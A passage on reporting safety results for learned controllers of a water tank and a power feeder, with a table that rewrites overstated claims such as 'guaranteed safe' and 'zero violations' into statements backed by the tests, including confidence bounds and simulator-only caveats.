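Pan and colleagues write that strong results on their benchmark should count as evidence of an algorithm's ability, "not as a guarantee of safe real-world power system operation". Many summaries are less careful, so the table replaces common phrases with claims that the examples above would support.

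| Overstated wording | Supported wording |
|---|---|
| "The tank controller is guaranteed safe." | "In the tank model, the controller with its filter keeps the level between 1 and 5 m at every hour, for any demand from 0.1 to 0.5 m an hour and any start in the invariant set." |
| "Zero violations" (tank, 2,995 clean runs) | "None of 2,995 independent one-day runs had a violation. With 95% confidence, at most 0.1% of runs from the stated demand model do." |
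| "Zero violations" (feeder, 30 days) | "No voltage left the band on 30 simulated days, and none would have without control. If the days are independent, at most 9.5% of such days have a violation, with 95% confidence." |
| "Withstands worst-case attacks" | "A search of 10,000 runs found no violation. The smallest margin was 1 cm. The search does not give a violation probability." |
| "The filter prevents every violation." | "The filter keeps the level within its limits while demand is at most 0.5 m an hour. In the test with fires, it found no safe setting in 31 hours, and one run had a violation." |
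| "Trained to be safe" (penalty only) | "Training penalised violations. The finished controller has not been tested or verified, so its violation rate is unknown." |
| "Saves energy safely" | "The controller saved €4.10 a day on average over 500 simulated days. A separate test covers safety." |
| "Ready for the real plant" | "All results come from a simulator. Plant records have not yet shown how often demand exceeds 0.5 m an hour." |
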